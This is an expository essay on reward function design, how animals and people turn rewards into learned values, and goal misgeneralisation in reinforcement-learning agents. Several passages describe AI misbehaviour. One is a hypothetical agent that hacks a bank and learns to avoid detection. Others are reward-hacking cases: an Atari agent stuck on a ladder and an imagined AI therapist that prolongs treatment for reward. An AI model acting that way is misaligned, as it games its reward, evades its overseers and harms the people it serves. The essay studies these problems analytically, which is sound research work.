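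Chen and Macosko think the simplicity of such rewards may be central to the alignment problem. Evolution produced many drives that keep one another in check, while engineers add a reward based on human preferences to a network that has already done most of its learning. This is a suggestion rather than a finding. They also describe how the elaborate human reward system leads people to refined sugar and addictive drugs, so having many drives doesn't by itself prevent trouble.

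Unlike the genome, engineers can examine a trained network, collect examples of honest and dishonest answers, and train a preference model that has already learned about honesty from text. Turner's argument therefore doesn't carry over directly to machines. But the preference model still responds only to what looks honest to the people who supplied the comparisons.

The optimal reward problem also matters to engineers, because a reward that differs from the designer's real aim can work better than one that matches it. Singh and colleagues' simulated birds ate far more worms when the reward encouraged a way of searching, though the researchers needed an extensive search to find such a reward. For anyone writing a reward function by hand, they agree with the advice in Sutton and Barto's textbook to use reward to tell an agent what to achieve, not how to achieve it, because agents often learn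 to collect the rewards for intermediate steps and never finish the task.

### A field of reward function design

Byrnes argues that researchers should study what he calls reward function design as a subject in its own right. He estimates that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning spends a few paragraphs on what the reward function should be and the rest on how to maximise it. He says neuroscientists interested in AI likewise study the cortex and dopamine much more than the hypothalamus and brainstem. Yet a small change to a reward function, such as swapping the rewards for winning and losing at a board game, can reverse what an agent learns.

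He groups the possible ingredients of a steering subsystem into three categories. Some, such as curiosity, may be necessary for general intelligence. Others, such as the instincts behind compassion and guilt, are typical of humans but not necessary for general intelligence, since some highly capable people largely lack them. The third category is anything a programmer might invent, such as a drive to increase a bank balance.

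Byrnes expects developers to include the first kind because they have to, and to add invented drives because these are easy to write and work well at first. A drive to increase a bank balance would work until the agent could hack the bank. Punishing the agent for hacking would not necessarily help, because the program can punish only what it detects, and the agent might learn to avoid detection. He therefore wants researchers to work out how the human reward system produces kindness, at least some of the time, and to look for new kinds of reward function for machines.

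Parts of this field already exist. Researchers have worked for decades on reward shaping, which adds rewards to speed up learning, and on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people want from what they do. Byrnes would include both in the field, but he doubts that inverse reinforcement learning solves the problems he worries about, because an agent that builds its own model of the world would first have to identify which part of that model corresponds to a human or to human wishes. He also questions whether an agent that wants whatever a particular person wants at the moment would be much safer.

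His case also depends on his forecast that the most powerful future systems will be brain-like agents that learn mainly from reward. He considers such agents a different and much harder problem than today's language models. If the forecast is wrong, a better theory of reward functions would still be useful, but less important.

Even a well-designed reward function might not be enough to make an AI benevolent. Murray Shanahan, a professor of robotics, wrote in a 2015 book that an AI with a suitably designed reward function would be sure to be benevolent. Byrnes welcomes the emphasis on reward but thinks Shanahan treats the reward function and the agent's goals as the same thing. The two can differ in animals. A chick's inborn detector responds to anything with a head and neck, but within days the chick wants one particular hen.

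## How rewards become learned values

A chick that follows one particular hen has learned to value her. Temporal-difference learning suggests a simple way animals could learn values in general. Whatever tends to come before reward gets a high value estimate, and the animal then pursues it. This explanation works well for some cues, but animals also chase things even when this makes them lose food, and suddenly want things they have only ever disliked.

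### A cue that predicts another cue

Psychologists call it second-order conditioning when a dog salivates at a new cue that has been paired only with the metronome. In one experiment from Pavlov's laboratory, the cue was a black square shown just before the metronome on trials without food.

Temporal-difference learning also predicts that the effect won't last. Suppose the metronome starts with an estimate of 1, α is 0.5 and γ is 1. On the first trial, the square's estimate rises from 0 to 0.5 because the square leads to a state worth 1, and the metronome's estimate falls to 0.5 because no food follows it. On the second trial, the two estimates start out equal, so the square's stays at 0.5 while the metronome's drops to 0.25. On the third, the square's estimate falls to 0.375. In experiments, second-order responses also tend to grow at first and then weaken if the pairings continue.

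The square might trigger salivation because the dog has stored a value for it, or because it reminds the dog of the metronome and so of food. In 1972 Ross Rizley and Robert Rescorla taught rats to fear one cue by pairing it with shocks, and a second cue by pairing it with the first. They then presented the first cue without shocks until the rats stopped fearing it, but the rats still feared the second. In 1975 Peter Holland and Rescorla made food less attractive to rats after similar training. The rats responded less to the cue that had come just before the food, but their response to the second-order cue hardly changed.

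A model-free learner would treat the second-order cue in this way, because it stores a value for the cue but not what that value was based on. However, it would not have changed its response to the cue nearest the food without first experiencing that cue with the less attractive food. In some experiments on pigeons, though, the second-order cue lost its effect along with the cue nearest the food, so animals don't always store the value separately.

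Animals will also work for a cue. In the 1930s the psychologist John Wolfe taught chimpanzees to put poker chips into a machine that gave them grapes, and the chimpanzees then pulled a heavy lever to get more chips. They had learned to pursue the chips, but perhaps only as a way to get grapes. To find out whether an animal wants a cue for its own sake, an experimenter has to see what the animal does with the cue when handling it doesn't help the animal get the reward.

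### Animals that treat the cue as food

Pavlov kept his dogs in harnesses. *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* suggests that if they had been free to move, some might have walked up to the bell, which psychologists now call sign-tracking. In 1968 Paul Brown and Herbert Jenkins lit a small disc for a few seconds before giving pigeons grain. The pigeons began to peck the disc, although the grain came whether they pecked or not. Jenkins and Bruce Moore later found that when the disc signalled grain, pigeons pecked it with an open beak, as they do when eating. When it signalled water, they pecked more slowly and with the beak nearly closed, as they do when drinking.

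In a 1969 experiment by David and Harriet Williams, a peck at the lit disc cancelled the grain. A learner that records how much reward each action brings should soon stop pecking, but many of the pigeons continued and lost a lot of grain. The value of the disc apparently produced the pecking directly, regardless of what pecking achieved.

Individuals differ in how much they come to value a cue that predicts a reward. When a lever slides out before food arrives, some rats, called sign-trackers, go to the lever, while others, called goal-trackers, wait at the food dish. Shelly Flagel and colleagues measured dopamine in both groups in 2011. As training went on, the dopamine response moved from the food to the lever in sign-trackers, as temporal-difference learning predicts, but not in goal-trackers, although they had learned equally well that the lever meant food. A drug that blocks dopamine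 kept rats from learning to approach the lever but not from learning to go to the dish. Sign-trackers will also work harder than goal-trackers just to make the lever appear.

The best-known cases of animals losing rewards through their own behavior come from Keller and Marian Breland, two American psychologists who trained animals for shows and advertisements. By 1961 they had conditioned more than 6,000 animals of 38 species, mostly with success. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes some of the failures.

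In one case, the Brelands tried to train a tame raccoon to put coins in a metal box for food. It quickly learned to pick up a coin. When they added the box, it rubbed the coin against the inside, pulled it out again and clutched it for several seconds before letting go. They then required two coins for each reward. The raccoon spent minutes rubbing the coins together and dipping them into the box, and the behavior got worse over time, even though rubbing never earned any food. The Brelands had to give up their plan for a display with a raccoon and a piggy bank.

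Pigs had a similar problem with large wooden coins. At first a pig carried each coin briskly to the bank. Over weeks or months it slowed down and began dropping the coin, rooting it along the ground with its snout and tossing it in the air. Eventually a pig might take ten minutes to move four coins about six feet, and one worked so slowly that it did not get enough to eat in a day. Making the pigs hungrier made the rooting worse. Chickens were supposed to peck plastic capsules off a slide, but about a fifth of them instead dragged the capsules into the cage and hammered them on the floor.

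The Brelands called this instinctive drift, because the animals drifted from what they had learned towards what their species does with food. Raccoons rub and wash crayfish, pigs root, and chickens break open seed pods. Model-free learning, which records what each action brings, should have led the raccoon to drop the coins in the box at once, because doing so had already brought it food. Instead, the coin seems to have become a cue for food, and the raccoon treated it like a crayfish. That would also explain why the problem got worse with training, since each reward would have strengthened the link between coin and food.

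The Brelands reported anecdotes from their business, not controlled experiments, and for most of the species they did not report how many animals departed from their training. But the pigeons that lost grain by pecking showed much the same thing in the laboratory. In both cases the reward arrived as the trainer intended, and how the animal came to respond to the cue depended on inherited ways of handling food.

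### Making the food unattractive

A rat that presses a lever for food may be pressing because it expects the food, or because pressing has been rewarded before. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson at Cambridge found a way to tell the difference in 1981. Their rats pressed a lever for one kind of pellet and received another kind without pressing. The experimenters then let the rats eat one kind and injected them with lithium chloride to make them feel sick, until the rats refused those pellets. Finally, they returned the lever but supplied no pellets, so the rats could not learn anything new about what pressing brought.

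A model-free learner should press the lever as much as before, because it has not yet pressed it and got a pellet it dislikes. But the rats made ill by the pellets they had worked for pressed less than the rats made ill by the free pellets, so they must have remembered which food the lever produced. Psychologists call this test devaluation, and they call behaviour that passes it goal-directed.

Adams found in 1982 that more training could remove the effect. Rats that had earned 100 pellets by pressing pressed less after the pellets were devalued, but rats that had earned 500 pressed almost as much as if there had been no devaluation, even though they would no longer eat the pellets. Psychologists call such pressing a habit. A common explanation is that an animal starts with model-based control, which needs little experience to work, and switches to model-free control once its stored values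 are reliable.

Overtraining produces habits less dependably than textbooks suggest. Rats with two levers that produce different foods can stay sensitive to devaluation even after long training. In 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five experiments in which they tried to produce habits in people by training them for longer, and none worked. Habits exist, but the number of repetitions is not enough to predict when they will form.

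Another version of the test does not involve illness. A mouse learns that two levers produce different foods, then eats as much as it likes of one of them. It usually switches at once to the lever for the other food. If hunger is part of the state, as Bennett suggests, this need not be planning. The mouse could look up separate value estimates for the same lever, say 1 when it has not eaten the food and 0.2 when it is full of it.

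He is right that the switch does not prove that the mouse is planning, but the mouse can look up the lower number only if it has already pressed the lever while full of that food and found the food less rewarding. Bernard Balleine's research in the early 1990s suggests that such experience matters. Rats that had learned to press while hungry went on pressing when full, unless they had previously eaten that food on a full stomach. The illness experiments are harder to explain with stored numbers, because the rats were no longer ill when they were tested. They had to link the lever to the pellet and the pellet to feeling sick. This is a very modest kind of model-based learning, much simpler than imagining a route through a maze.

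### Wanting something that was always unpleasant

Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge at the University of Michigan tested whether an animal can want a cue that has never led to anything good (*Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, 2013). They used 12 rats with small tubes in their mouths. When one lever slid out of the wall as a sound played, each rat received a squirt of water three times as salty as the sea. A lever on the opposite wall was followed by sugar water, and a third by nothing. The rats soon learned to nibble the sugar lever and turn away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the far wall.

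After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that imitate the signals of a severe salt shortage, a condition the rats had never been in. The next day they presented the levers without any salt or sugar. The rats went to the salt lever on its first appearance and sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other levers did not change, so they were not simply more excitable. When salt water later entered their mouths, they licked their lips as they normally did for sugar. A few days later, with their salt levels back to normal, the rats found the lever unattractive again, though slightly less so than before.

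Model-free learning gets this wrong. If the salt lever had an estimate of −1, showing the lever without salt would produce a reward of 0, which would move the estimate towards 0 but never above it. The estimate could become positive only after the rat had tasted salt in its new condition and liked it, and then only gradually. Bennett's suggestion about bodily states doesn't help either, because a rat that has never been short of salt has no stored estimate for that state.

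The explanation Robinson and Berridge give is that the rats remembered the taste the lever predicted, and that their brains worked out afresh how attractive that taste was now. Their idea has older roots. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* traces it to the psychologist Frederick Toates, who proposed in the 1980s that a cue for food becomes more or less attractive with hunger, just as food itself does. Other laboratories had also found that salt-deprived rats drink bitter or sour liquids that they had previously tasted mixed with salt, as *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* recounts. That paper adds a factor κ (kappa) for the state of the brain to the learned reward:

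attraction of the cue = (r + log κ) + γV(next state)

When the animal is in the same state as during training, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the learned value doesn't change. If r is −1 and no later reward is expected, raising κ to 10 gives −1 + 2.3 = 1.3, and the cue becomes attractive without any new learning. The formula describes the reversal but doesn't explain why only the salt lever was affected. If κ were one number for the whole brain, the sugar lever should have become more attractive too, so something has to match the shortage to the right taste.

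The evidence is less consistent for actions than for cues. Robinson and Berridge cite earlier experiments in which rats trained to do something for salty food did not do it more when deprived of salt until they had tasted the salt again while deprived. They think the results differed because the lever in their own experiment was a cue the rats could be drawn to, whereas rats in the earlier experiments had to decide what to do from memories of what the action had been worth. But in another old experiment, salt deprivation did make rats press a lever more, and Robinson and Berridge have to suppose that this lever worked partly as a cue. Their own experiment had only 12 rats, though nearly all of them showed the effect.

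Animals can even come to want something that keeps hurting them. *Wanting what hurts* describes rats that received an electric shock whenever they touched a rod, while a laser activated neurons in their central amygdala. The rats climbed over a barrier to reach the rod and sought out sounds and smells associated with the shocks. The researchers think the rats wanted the rod and not the shock, much as a sign-tracker wants the lever.

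A learned value can depend on how the innate reward system currently evaluates an expected outcome, so it is not always a stored number. This makes it harder to use an animal's past rewards to predict what it will want.

### Three accounts of human values

People also value things that have much less to do with food and salt, such as honesty or a friend's good opinion. Writers on alignment have proposed several explanations of how reward could produce these values.

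Quintin Pope and Alex Turner published the shard theory of human values in 2022. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in certain situations. Their main example, which *Shard theory: is it true for humans?* retells, is a baby that likes juice. When juice touches the baby's tongue, the innate reward system produces a reward, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that came just before it, such as the one that led the baby to grab the pouch in front of it. The baby is then more likely to reach for a pouch the next time it sees one. Later rewards strengthen the thoughts that led it to turn round and look for a pouch, and eventually to remember that there is juice in the kitchen. By then it has a juice shard, which favours plans that lead to juice. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, applies the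 same process to friendship. If a friend's smile is rewarding, the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as telling a joke or arranging to meet, and a friendship shard forms.

The juice shard favours juice, not reward. The child may never have thought about reward, so its brain has had no chance to strengthen thoughts about getting more of it. Turner makes the same argument about machines in *Reward is not the optimization target*. If a program rewards a robot for putting away rubbish, training strengthens the parts of the robot's network that recognise rubbish and direct the robot to pick it up. Turner concludes that deep reinforcement learning agents will not come to value the reward signal primarily and for its own sake. He also argues that people should not read a reward function as a statement of how good each outcome is, because reward's role is to change the network.

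Turner's conclusion is a useful correction to the habit of calling every trained agent a reward maximiser. In the simplest training methods, the agent never receives the reward as an input. The program uses the number to adjust the agent's connections and then discards it. But the conclusion does not hold for every design. *When is reward ever the optimization target?* reports that the writer Gwern Branwen objected that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. DeepMind's MuZero, for example, learns to predict reward and searches for moves that it predicts will lead to high reward. An agent that knows it is in training could also come to care about reward, even if its designers used a simple method. Whether it would depends on what training happens to strengthen, which Turner's argument does not settle.

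*Shard Theory*, David Udell's August 2022 overview, acknowledges weak points in the theory. Udell supposes that the brain assigns credit crudely, perhaps by strengthening whatever was new in the past 30 seconds. But people get better at learning from their mistakes as they grow older, sometimes long after the event and without any new reward or punishment. Udell had no good explanation for this and thought the theory would probably not work out. A commenter with 23 years in computational neuroscience, responding to *Shard theory: is it true for humans?*, thinks the theory is right about how artificial networks learn from reward but wrong about people.

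The salt experiment is also hard for shard theory to explain. Every encounter with the lever had taught the rats to avoid it, so they had learned no shard that favoured it. The theory would have to allow that the innate reward system can change what an animal wants now, as well as strengthen thoughts that have already led to reward.

Steven Byrnes's account allows for this. He thinks the brain has a learned critic that scores thoughts, including plans, memories, sights and sounds. If the thought of going to the kitchen scores well, a person keeps thinking it and acts on it, but if it scores badly, another thought replaces it. Other learned predictors signal to the steering subsystem what a thought is likely to lead to, such as a salty taste, and the steering subsystem can respond according to the state of the body. When a rat is short of salt, the thought of the lever comes with a prediction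 of salt, which its body now needs.

Byrnes also thinks the brain makes no fundamental distinction between means and ends. A person may have started saving to buy a house, but the critic scores the thought of a large bank balance just as it scores the thought of dinner, and doesn't label either as a means. People can still reason about which is which, but they often find it hard to say whether they want a promotion for the money or for itself. On this account, the brain may hold no answer beyond how the scores would change if the circumstances did. Unlike Turner, Byrnes expects that a capable agent of this kind would develop at least some desire to trigger its own reward once it understood where the reward came from.

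Beren Millidge, who has worked in neuroscience and machine learning, argues that both accounts leave out the main source of human values. In his view, people developed ideas such as fairness and duty over a very long time because large groups could not stay together without them. He thinks children learn these values mostly through language, by learning to predict what people say and how they connect ideas. Inborn drives give the words some of their force, but language lets people value things that no drive could detect.

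This account explains better than the other two why people in one culture agree about things few of them have ever been rewarded for. But someone can learn what a religion forbids without wanting to obey, so predicting what people say about a value is not the same as holding it. Millidge needs the drives, or something like Byrnes's critic, to explain the difference. Language can't explain learned values in general either, since rats and pigeons have them.

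### Refusing heroin

Udell tests shard theory against the case of people who know that heroin would be intensely rewarding but refuse it because of how it would change what they want. Simple model-free learning cannot represent this reason. In such a model, someone who has never taken heroin has no estimate of its value, and someone who has taken it once and enjoyed it has a high estimate.

In shard theory, the person refuses heroin because they foresee that it would build up a strong heroin shard, which would later override their other shards. Those shards influence the decision while they are still strong enough to prevent this. An agent that cared only about total reward might also refuse, if it expected years of illness and poverty to outweigh the pleasure, so Udell's claim that the refusal would be inexplicable if trained agents were after reward goes too far. Shard theory better explains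 why someone keeps away from bars all week and then drinks heavily after walking into one. The sight of the bar activates a shard that was inactive while the person was making plans at home.

In Byrnes's account, a person avoids heroin because the thought of taking it brings with it the thought of becoming an addict who neglects their children, and the critic gives that a very low score. This explanation is simpler than one in which parts of the person negotiate, and it also covers the relapse, because a different situation brings different thoughts to mind. But it suggests that the person may be avoiding a future they dislike rather than protecting what they want now. One could try to separate these two explanations by imagining a pill that would leave everyone healthy and comfortable but make a mother stop caring about her children. Many mothers would refuse it. Shard theory predicts this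 because a shard for the children would veto the pill, but Byrnes's theory predicts it too, because the thought of not caring about them scores badly now. It is therefore hard to tell the two theories apart by what people refuse.

Both accounts are incomplete without Millidge's view about language, because most people who avoid heroin have never seen anyone take it. They know what addiction does from what other people have told them, and the word "addict" already had negative connotations when they learned it. But language alone can't be what protects them, since many smokers can describe the dangers of smoking.

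The salt experiment suggests why even a strong learned dislike of a drug may not keep someone from wanting it. Robinson and Berridge think that drugs can change the brain's reward circuits so that cues for the drug become intensely attractive, even to someone who expects the experience to be unpleasant. They showed this effect for salt, which animals need and have evolved to seek when they run short, so applying it to heroin is a hypothesis. If this is right, a former user may sincerely reject the drug one day and want it the next, without having learned anything in between.

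### Confusing means with ends

The brain may score means and ends in the same way. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) prove in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that when an agent confuses the two, even slightly, the result can be as bad as possible.

Their example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. If it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability ε at each step and arrives at a state called the means, where the reward is −1. It can stay there or move on to a third state, the end, where it receives a large reward M. It always returns from the end to the common state. The best policy is to keep moving, and the worst is to go to the means and stay there, earning −1 at every step.

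Let M be 100 and ε be 0.01. An agent that keeps moving takes 102 steps on average to complete a round: 100 in the common state and one in each of the others. It earns 100 − 1 = 99 per round, or about 0.97 a step. The means has a high value despite its negative reward, because an agent there has finished the long wait in the common state and is one step from the end. The table gives each state's value relative to the common state, along with a mistaken reward made of 95 per cent true reward and 5 per cent value.

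| State | True reward | Value | Mistaken reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Means | −1 | 97.1 | 3.9 |
| End | 100 | 99.0 | 99.95 |

Under the mistaken reward, an agent that keeps moving earns (3.9 + 99.95) / 102, or about 1.02 a step, while one that stays at the means earns 3.9 a step. The agent that does best by this reward therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 at every step. This happens even though the mistaken reward looks almost right, since the end is still worth far more than anything else. With these numbers, a mixture containing 1 per cent value would do no harm, but 3 per cent would be enough to make the agent stay. According to the theorem, for any fixed share of value, however small, the agent ends up with the worst possible outcome once M is large enough and ε small enough.

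Designers can make this mistake without noticing, because people's choices reflect what they expect as well as what they enjoy. Marklund and colleagues imagine an assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and be thinking of her health. If she dislikes them, an assistant that assumes she likes them will cook her more vegetables when she would rather have a healthier ice cream.

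The usual way to learn a reward function from human comparisons makes the same assumption. People choose which of two short clips of behaviour they prefer, and their choice is treated as a judgement of the rewards within the clips. But a person may well prefer a clip because it ends in a promising position. Marklund and colleagues show that if people judge this way, and compare enough single steps, the learned reward is the value plus a constant. Longer clips give a mixture of reward and value.

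Something like this happened in 2018, when Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games with rewards learned from people. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there, because the learned reward was high where a person would expect to go on and succeed. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people who wash their hands compulsively. A good therapist asks a patient to wait a minute before washing, then longer. If the learned reward counts each short success, the AI could get more reward by repeating the first exercise indefinitely than by curing the patient, because a cured patient would leave.

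The theorem covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect the problem to arise wherever the best states are hard to revisit and a promising but unrewarding state is easy to stay in, but they have not proved this. They also think real learned rewards are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value.

An animal that learns by temporal differences does not automatically fall into this trap, even though its critic values means as highly as ends. If an agent stays at the means, its next state is the same as its present one, so when γ is 1 the two value estimates in δ cancel and only the reward r, which is −1, remains. The agent therefore learns that staying is bad. It falls into the trap only when the value estimate replaces r. An inherited way of handling food explains the behaviour of the Brelands' raccoon better than a mistaken reward does, although the raccoon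 seemed to be caught in the trap when it held on to coins it had to give up to get food.

Engineers can use the same subtraction. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that adding a bonus of γ times the next state's score minus the current state's score leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever scores the designer chooses. A designer can therefore safely reward progress up the ladder by taking the bonus back when the agent climbs down. This is harder when the reward comes from human judgements, because nobody knows how much of each judgement is about the future. Bradley Knox and colleagues studied judgements of how good each action is compared with the best one available. Used as the reward, a perfect record of these judgements would also leave the best policy unchanged, but agents trained on an approximate record did poorly.

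## How learned values carry over to new situations

No animal meets exactly the same situation twice, so the values it learns must extend to somewhat different situations. Reward doesn't determine how far they extend, or in which direction. A dog that finds food behind a green door on the left can learn to seek out green doors or doors on the left, and in either case it will keep finding food until someone swaps the doors.

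### Colours near the trained one

In 1956 Norman Guttman and Harry Kalish rewarded pigeons for pecking at a small disc lit with a single wavelength of light. For some birds this was 550 nanometres, a yellowish green. The researchers then stopped the rewards and showed the birds other colours. According to Scientific American's *Experiments in Discrimination*, pigeons peck at these too, but less the further the wavelength is from the one they learned. Psychologists call this decline a generalisation gradient.

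A pigeon trained to peck at one colour may also peck at another, even if it can tell them apart. Guttman and Kalish had expected wider generalisation curves where pigeons find colours hard to distinguish, but the curves had much the same shape in different parts of the spectrum. How generalisation relates to the ability to tell colours apart became one of the main topics of the next 25 years of research, which Honig and Urcuioli reviewed in 1981. The psychologist Roger Shepard argued in 1987 that generalising is a sensible guess about the world. If one berry is edible, a slightly redder one probably is too, but the guess gets riskier as the berries get less alike.

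The steepness of the curve also depends on what the animal has had reason to tell apart. In 1960 Herbert Jenkins and Robert Harrison rewarded one group of pigeons for pecking with a 1,000-hertz tone always on. These birds later pecked about equally whatever the pitch. A second group got food for pecking when the tone was on but not when it was off, and these birds later pecked much less when the pitch was far from 1,000 hertz.

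Animals trained with the same rewards can learn to respond to different features. In 1961, George Reynolds gave two pigeons food for pecking at a white triangle on a red background, and nothing for pecking at a white circle on a green one. When he then presented the shapes and colours separately, one bird pecked almost only at the red light and the other almost only at the triangle. Responding to either feature would have earned every reward in training, so no one could have told from the birds' performance in training which feature each had learned.

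### Stronger than the original

An animal may respond most strongly to a stimulus it has never met. In 1959 Harley Hanson rewarded pigeons with food for pecking at light of 550 nanometres but not at a slightly longer wavelength. When he tested them on a range of colours, they pecked most at about 540 nanometres, which is further from the unrewarded colour than the rewarded colour is. Psychologists call this peak shift.

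Kenneth Spence's 1937 explanation was that the effects of reward and non-reward both spread to similar stimuli and add up. Suppose reward gives a 550-nanometre light a strength of 10, non-reward gives a 560-nanometre light a strength of −6, and both effects fall off along bell-shaped curves with a standard deviation of 20 nanometres.

| Wavelength | Effect of reward | Effect of non-reward | Total |
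|---|---|---|---|
| 530 | 6.1 | −1.9 | 4.1 |
| 540 | 8.8 | −3.6 | 5.2 |
| 550 | 10.0 | −5.3 | 4.7 |
| 560 | 8.8 | −6.0 | 2.8 |

Spence's sum is highest at 540 nm, where Hanson's birds pecked most. But it also predicts that they would peck less at their peak than birds trained only with 550 nm light, and they pecked more.

The effect also occurs with brightness. Ernst, Engberg and Thomas (1971), in *On the form of stimulus generalization curves for visual intensity*, trained 12 pigeons to peck at one brightness and not at another, and in all 12 the peak moved away from the unrewarded brightness. Length can produce something similar. In *Asymmetrical Generalization of Length in the Rat*, rats that had learned that a 50-centimetre panel signalled reward responded more strongly to a 100-centimetre one. If the rats saw the long panel as the short one plus an extra piece, that would explain an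 equally strong response but not a stronger one.

Inborn responses can overshoot in the same way. A herring gull chick pecks at the red spot on its parent's bill to get food. Nikolaas Tinbergen and Albert Perdeck found around 1950 that chicks pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a realistic model of a gull's head. Tinbergen also described oystercatchers that tried to brood a giant artificial egg rather than their own. Selection had shaped these responses only through the bills and eggs that birds came across, so chicks that would prefer the rod had never been at a disadvantage.

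### Taste, light and illness

Reynolds's two pigeons learned different features. Often, though, all members of a species learn the same feature, because they inherit a bias towards connecting certain things.

The American psychologist John Garcia came across the best-known case while studying low doses of radiation. The doses seemed to have little effect on his rats, except that they drank less in the radiation chamber, where the water came in plastic bottles. In their home cages, they drank normally from glass. Garcia suspected that the plastic changed the taste of the water and that the rats had come to associate that taste with feeling ill.

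In 1966 John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats saccharin-sweetened water from a spout that set off a light and a noise at each lick. Some rats got an electric shock to the feet after drinking, and others were made ill with radiation or an injection of lithium. The researchers then tested the sweet taste and the light and noise separately. Shocked rats avoided the light and noise far more than the taste, and rats that had been ill did the reverse. Garcia (1981) recalls that several journals rejected the paper. He repeated the experiment using the size and taste of food pellets, and again shock made rats avoid pellets by size, while illness made them avoid pellets by taste.

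The Rescorla-Wagner rule can't produce this reversal. If the cue's learning rate, α, is 0.4 for taste and 0.1 for light, taste gains four times as much associative strength as light on the first trial, whatever the outcome. Changing the outcome's learning rate, β, speeds up or slows down learning about both cues. To match the behavior of Garcia's rats, the rule would need a separate learning rate for each pairing of cue and outcome.

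Domjan (2015), in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, points out that the original experiment had no control groups, a weakness that textbooks rarely mention. Illness might simply make a rat wary of unfamiliar tastes for a while, and shock might make it wary of lights and noises. Michael Domjan and Van Miller found such effects, but the wariness was gone five minutes after a shock and six hours after an illness.

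They then designed an experiment in which temporary wariness could not affect the result. Each rat drank from a spout that produced either a flash of light or a sweet taste, and got either a shock or an injection that made it ill. The next day it got the other treatment, so all these rats had experienced both shock and illness before the final test on day six. The rats almost completely stopped drinking when the spout produced a light that had come before shock or a taste that had come before illness. They showed no sign of having learned the other two combinations.

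Adult rats might have learned from experience that food can upset the stomach and lights don't, so Domjan and his colleagues tested pups one day after birth. The pups' eyes and ears were still closed, so the researchers replaced the light with the feel of a cardboard floor. After illness, the pups avoided the taste but not the cardboard, and after shock, they avoided the cardboard but not the taste. Domjan thinks a strong genetic basis is the most plausible explanation, though he counts fewer than a dozen papers that test all four combinations of cue and outcome, compared with about three thousand on learned taste aversions.

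An experiment on fruit flies provides more direct evidence that selection can shape such a bias. Dunlap and Stephens (2014), in *Experimental evolution of prepared learning*, kept populations of flies in environments where either colour or odour was the more reliable sign of an unpleasant taste. The experiment ran for dozens of generations, as *Origins of Knowledge* recounts. The flies evolved to learn better about whichever cue was more reliable. *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning of learning* treats Garcia's effect as the same kind of tuning, in which selection adjusts how readily a shared learning mechanism picks up particular things.

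An animal can inherit both a sense of what is good and a guess about which feature of an experience mattered. The guess tends to be right in environments like those its ancestors lived in. An animal with the same rewards but a different guess would learn to avoid something else.

### The coin at the end of the level

An artificial agent trained from scratch has no ancestors to inherit biases from, and its connections start out random. But the layout of its network and its training algorithm still bias it by making some features easier to learn than others.

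Goal misgeneralisation is the competent pursuit of a goal that coincided with the intended one only in training. The standard example is an experiment that Lauro Langosco and colleagues published in 2022, using a simple platform game called CoinRun. Their agent was trained to run and jump through a level to reach a coin, which was always at the far right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles skilfully. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) stresses that the reward was correct, since the agent received it if and only if it collected the coin.

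The same researchers trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It usually went to the gem, which suggested that these networks respond more to colour than to shape. In 2023, Karolis Ramanauskas and Özgür Şimşek trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified maze to investigate this preference. They traced it to agents that detected the goal through one of the image's colour channels. They also found that repeating the same training with different random numbers could change an agent's preference, so some agents, like Reynolds's pigeons, learned different things from identical training.

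An agent may also have learned both goals. In 2023 Ulisse Mini and colleagues studied a network that had learned to find cheese near the top right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, depending on the layout. The researchers found eleven channels in the network that tracked the cheese, and they could partly steer the agent by altering them.

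### Many agents in one maze

The CoinRun experiments showed that an agent can learn the wrong goal but gave no way to predict which one. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to use an agent's training history alone to predict what it would pursue.

Their agents moved around mazes of eight squares by eight, which they saw as small colour images. Each maze contained a goal object, which was a black, red or blue cross, diamond, plus sign or ring. Reaching it earned a reward of 1 and ended the attempt, while any other step earned a reward of −0.1. The agents learned by PPO in one or two stages of three million steps each, with one goal object per stage. An agent might learn to find blue diamonds and then red crosses.

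Brown and Young trained 298 agents: 12 on a single goal, 96 on two goals in succession, and 190 with distractors, which were extra objects that earned no reward. They then put every agent into mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They added green and two new shapes for these tests, which gave 24 objects and 276 pairs, and ran each pair 100 times.

The training did not require the agents to behave consistently in these tests. To find out whether they did, Brown and Young gave each object an Elo score, a rating used in chess. If object A scores 100 points more than object B, the agent should reach A first 64 per cent of the time. They calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, the predictions were right 89.73 per cent of the time. The agents therefore had something like a ranking of objects, including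 objects they had never seen. Such a ranking need not involve much thought, because an agent that simply heads for whatever its network responds to most strongly would also have one.

Shape usually influenced the ranking more than colour. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things. But diamonds had a weak influence, and an agent trained on a red diamond mostly went for red things. Crosses had the most influence and black the least, probably because the maze walls were also black.

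The results on two-stage training come from the 108 agents that had no distractors. Agents often kept values from the first stage after the second. An agent that learned to find blue diamonds and then red crosses still went for blue things and diamonds, much more than an agent that had only learned about red crosses. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents came to value that feature more and learned less about the new feature. For example, an agent that learned to find red diamonds and then red crosses valued red highly but cared much less about crosses than an agent trained on red crosses alone.

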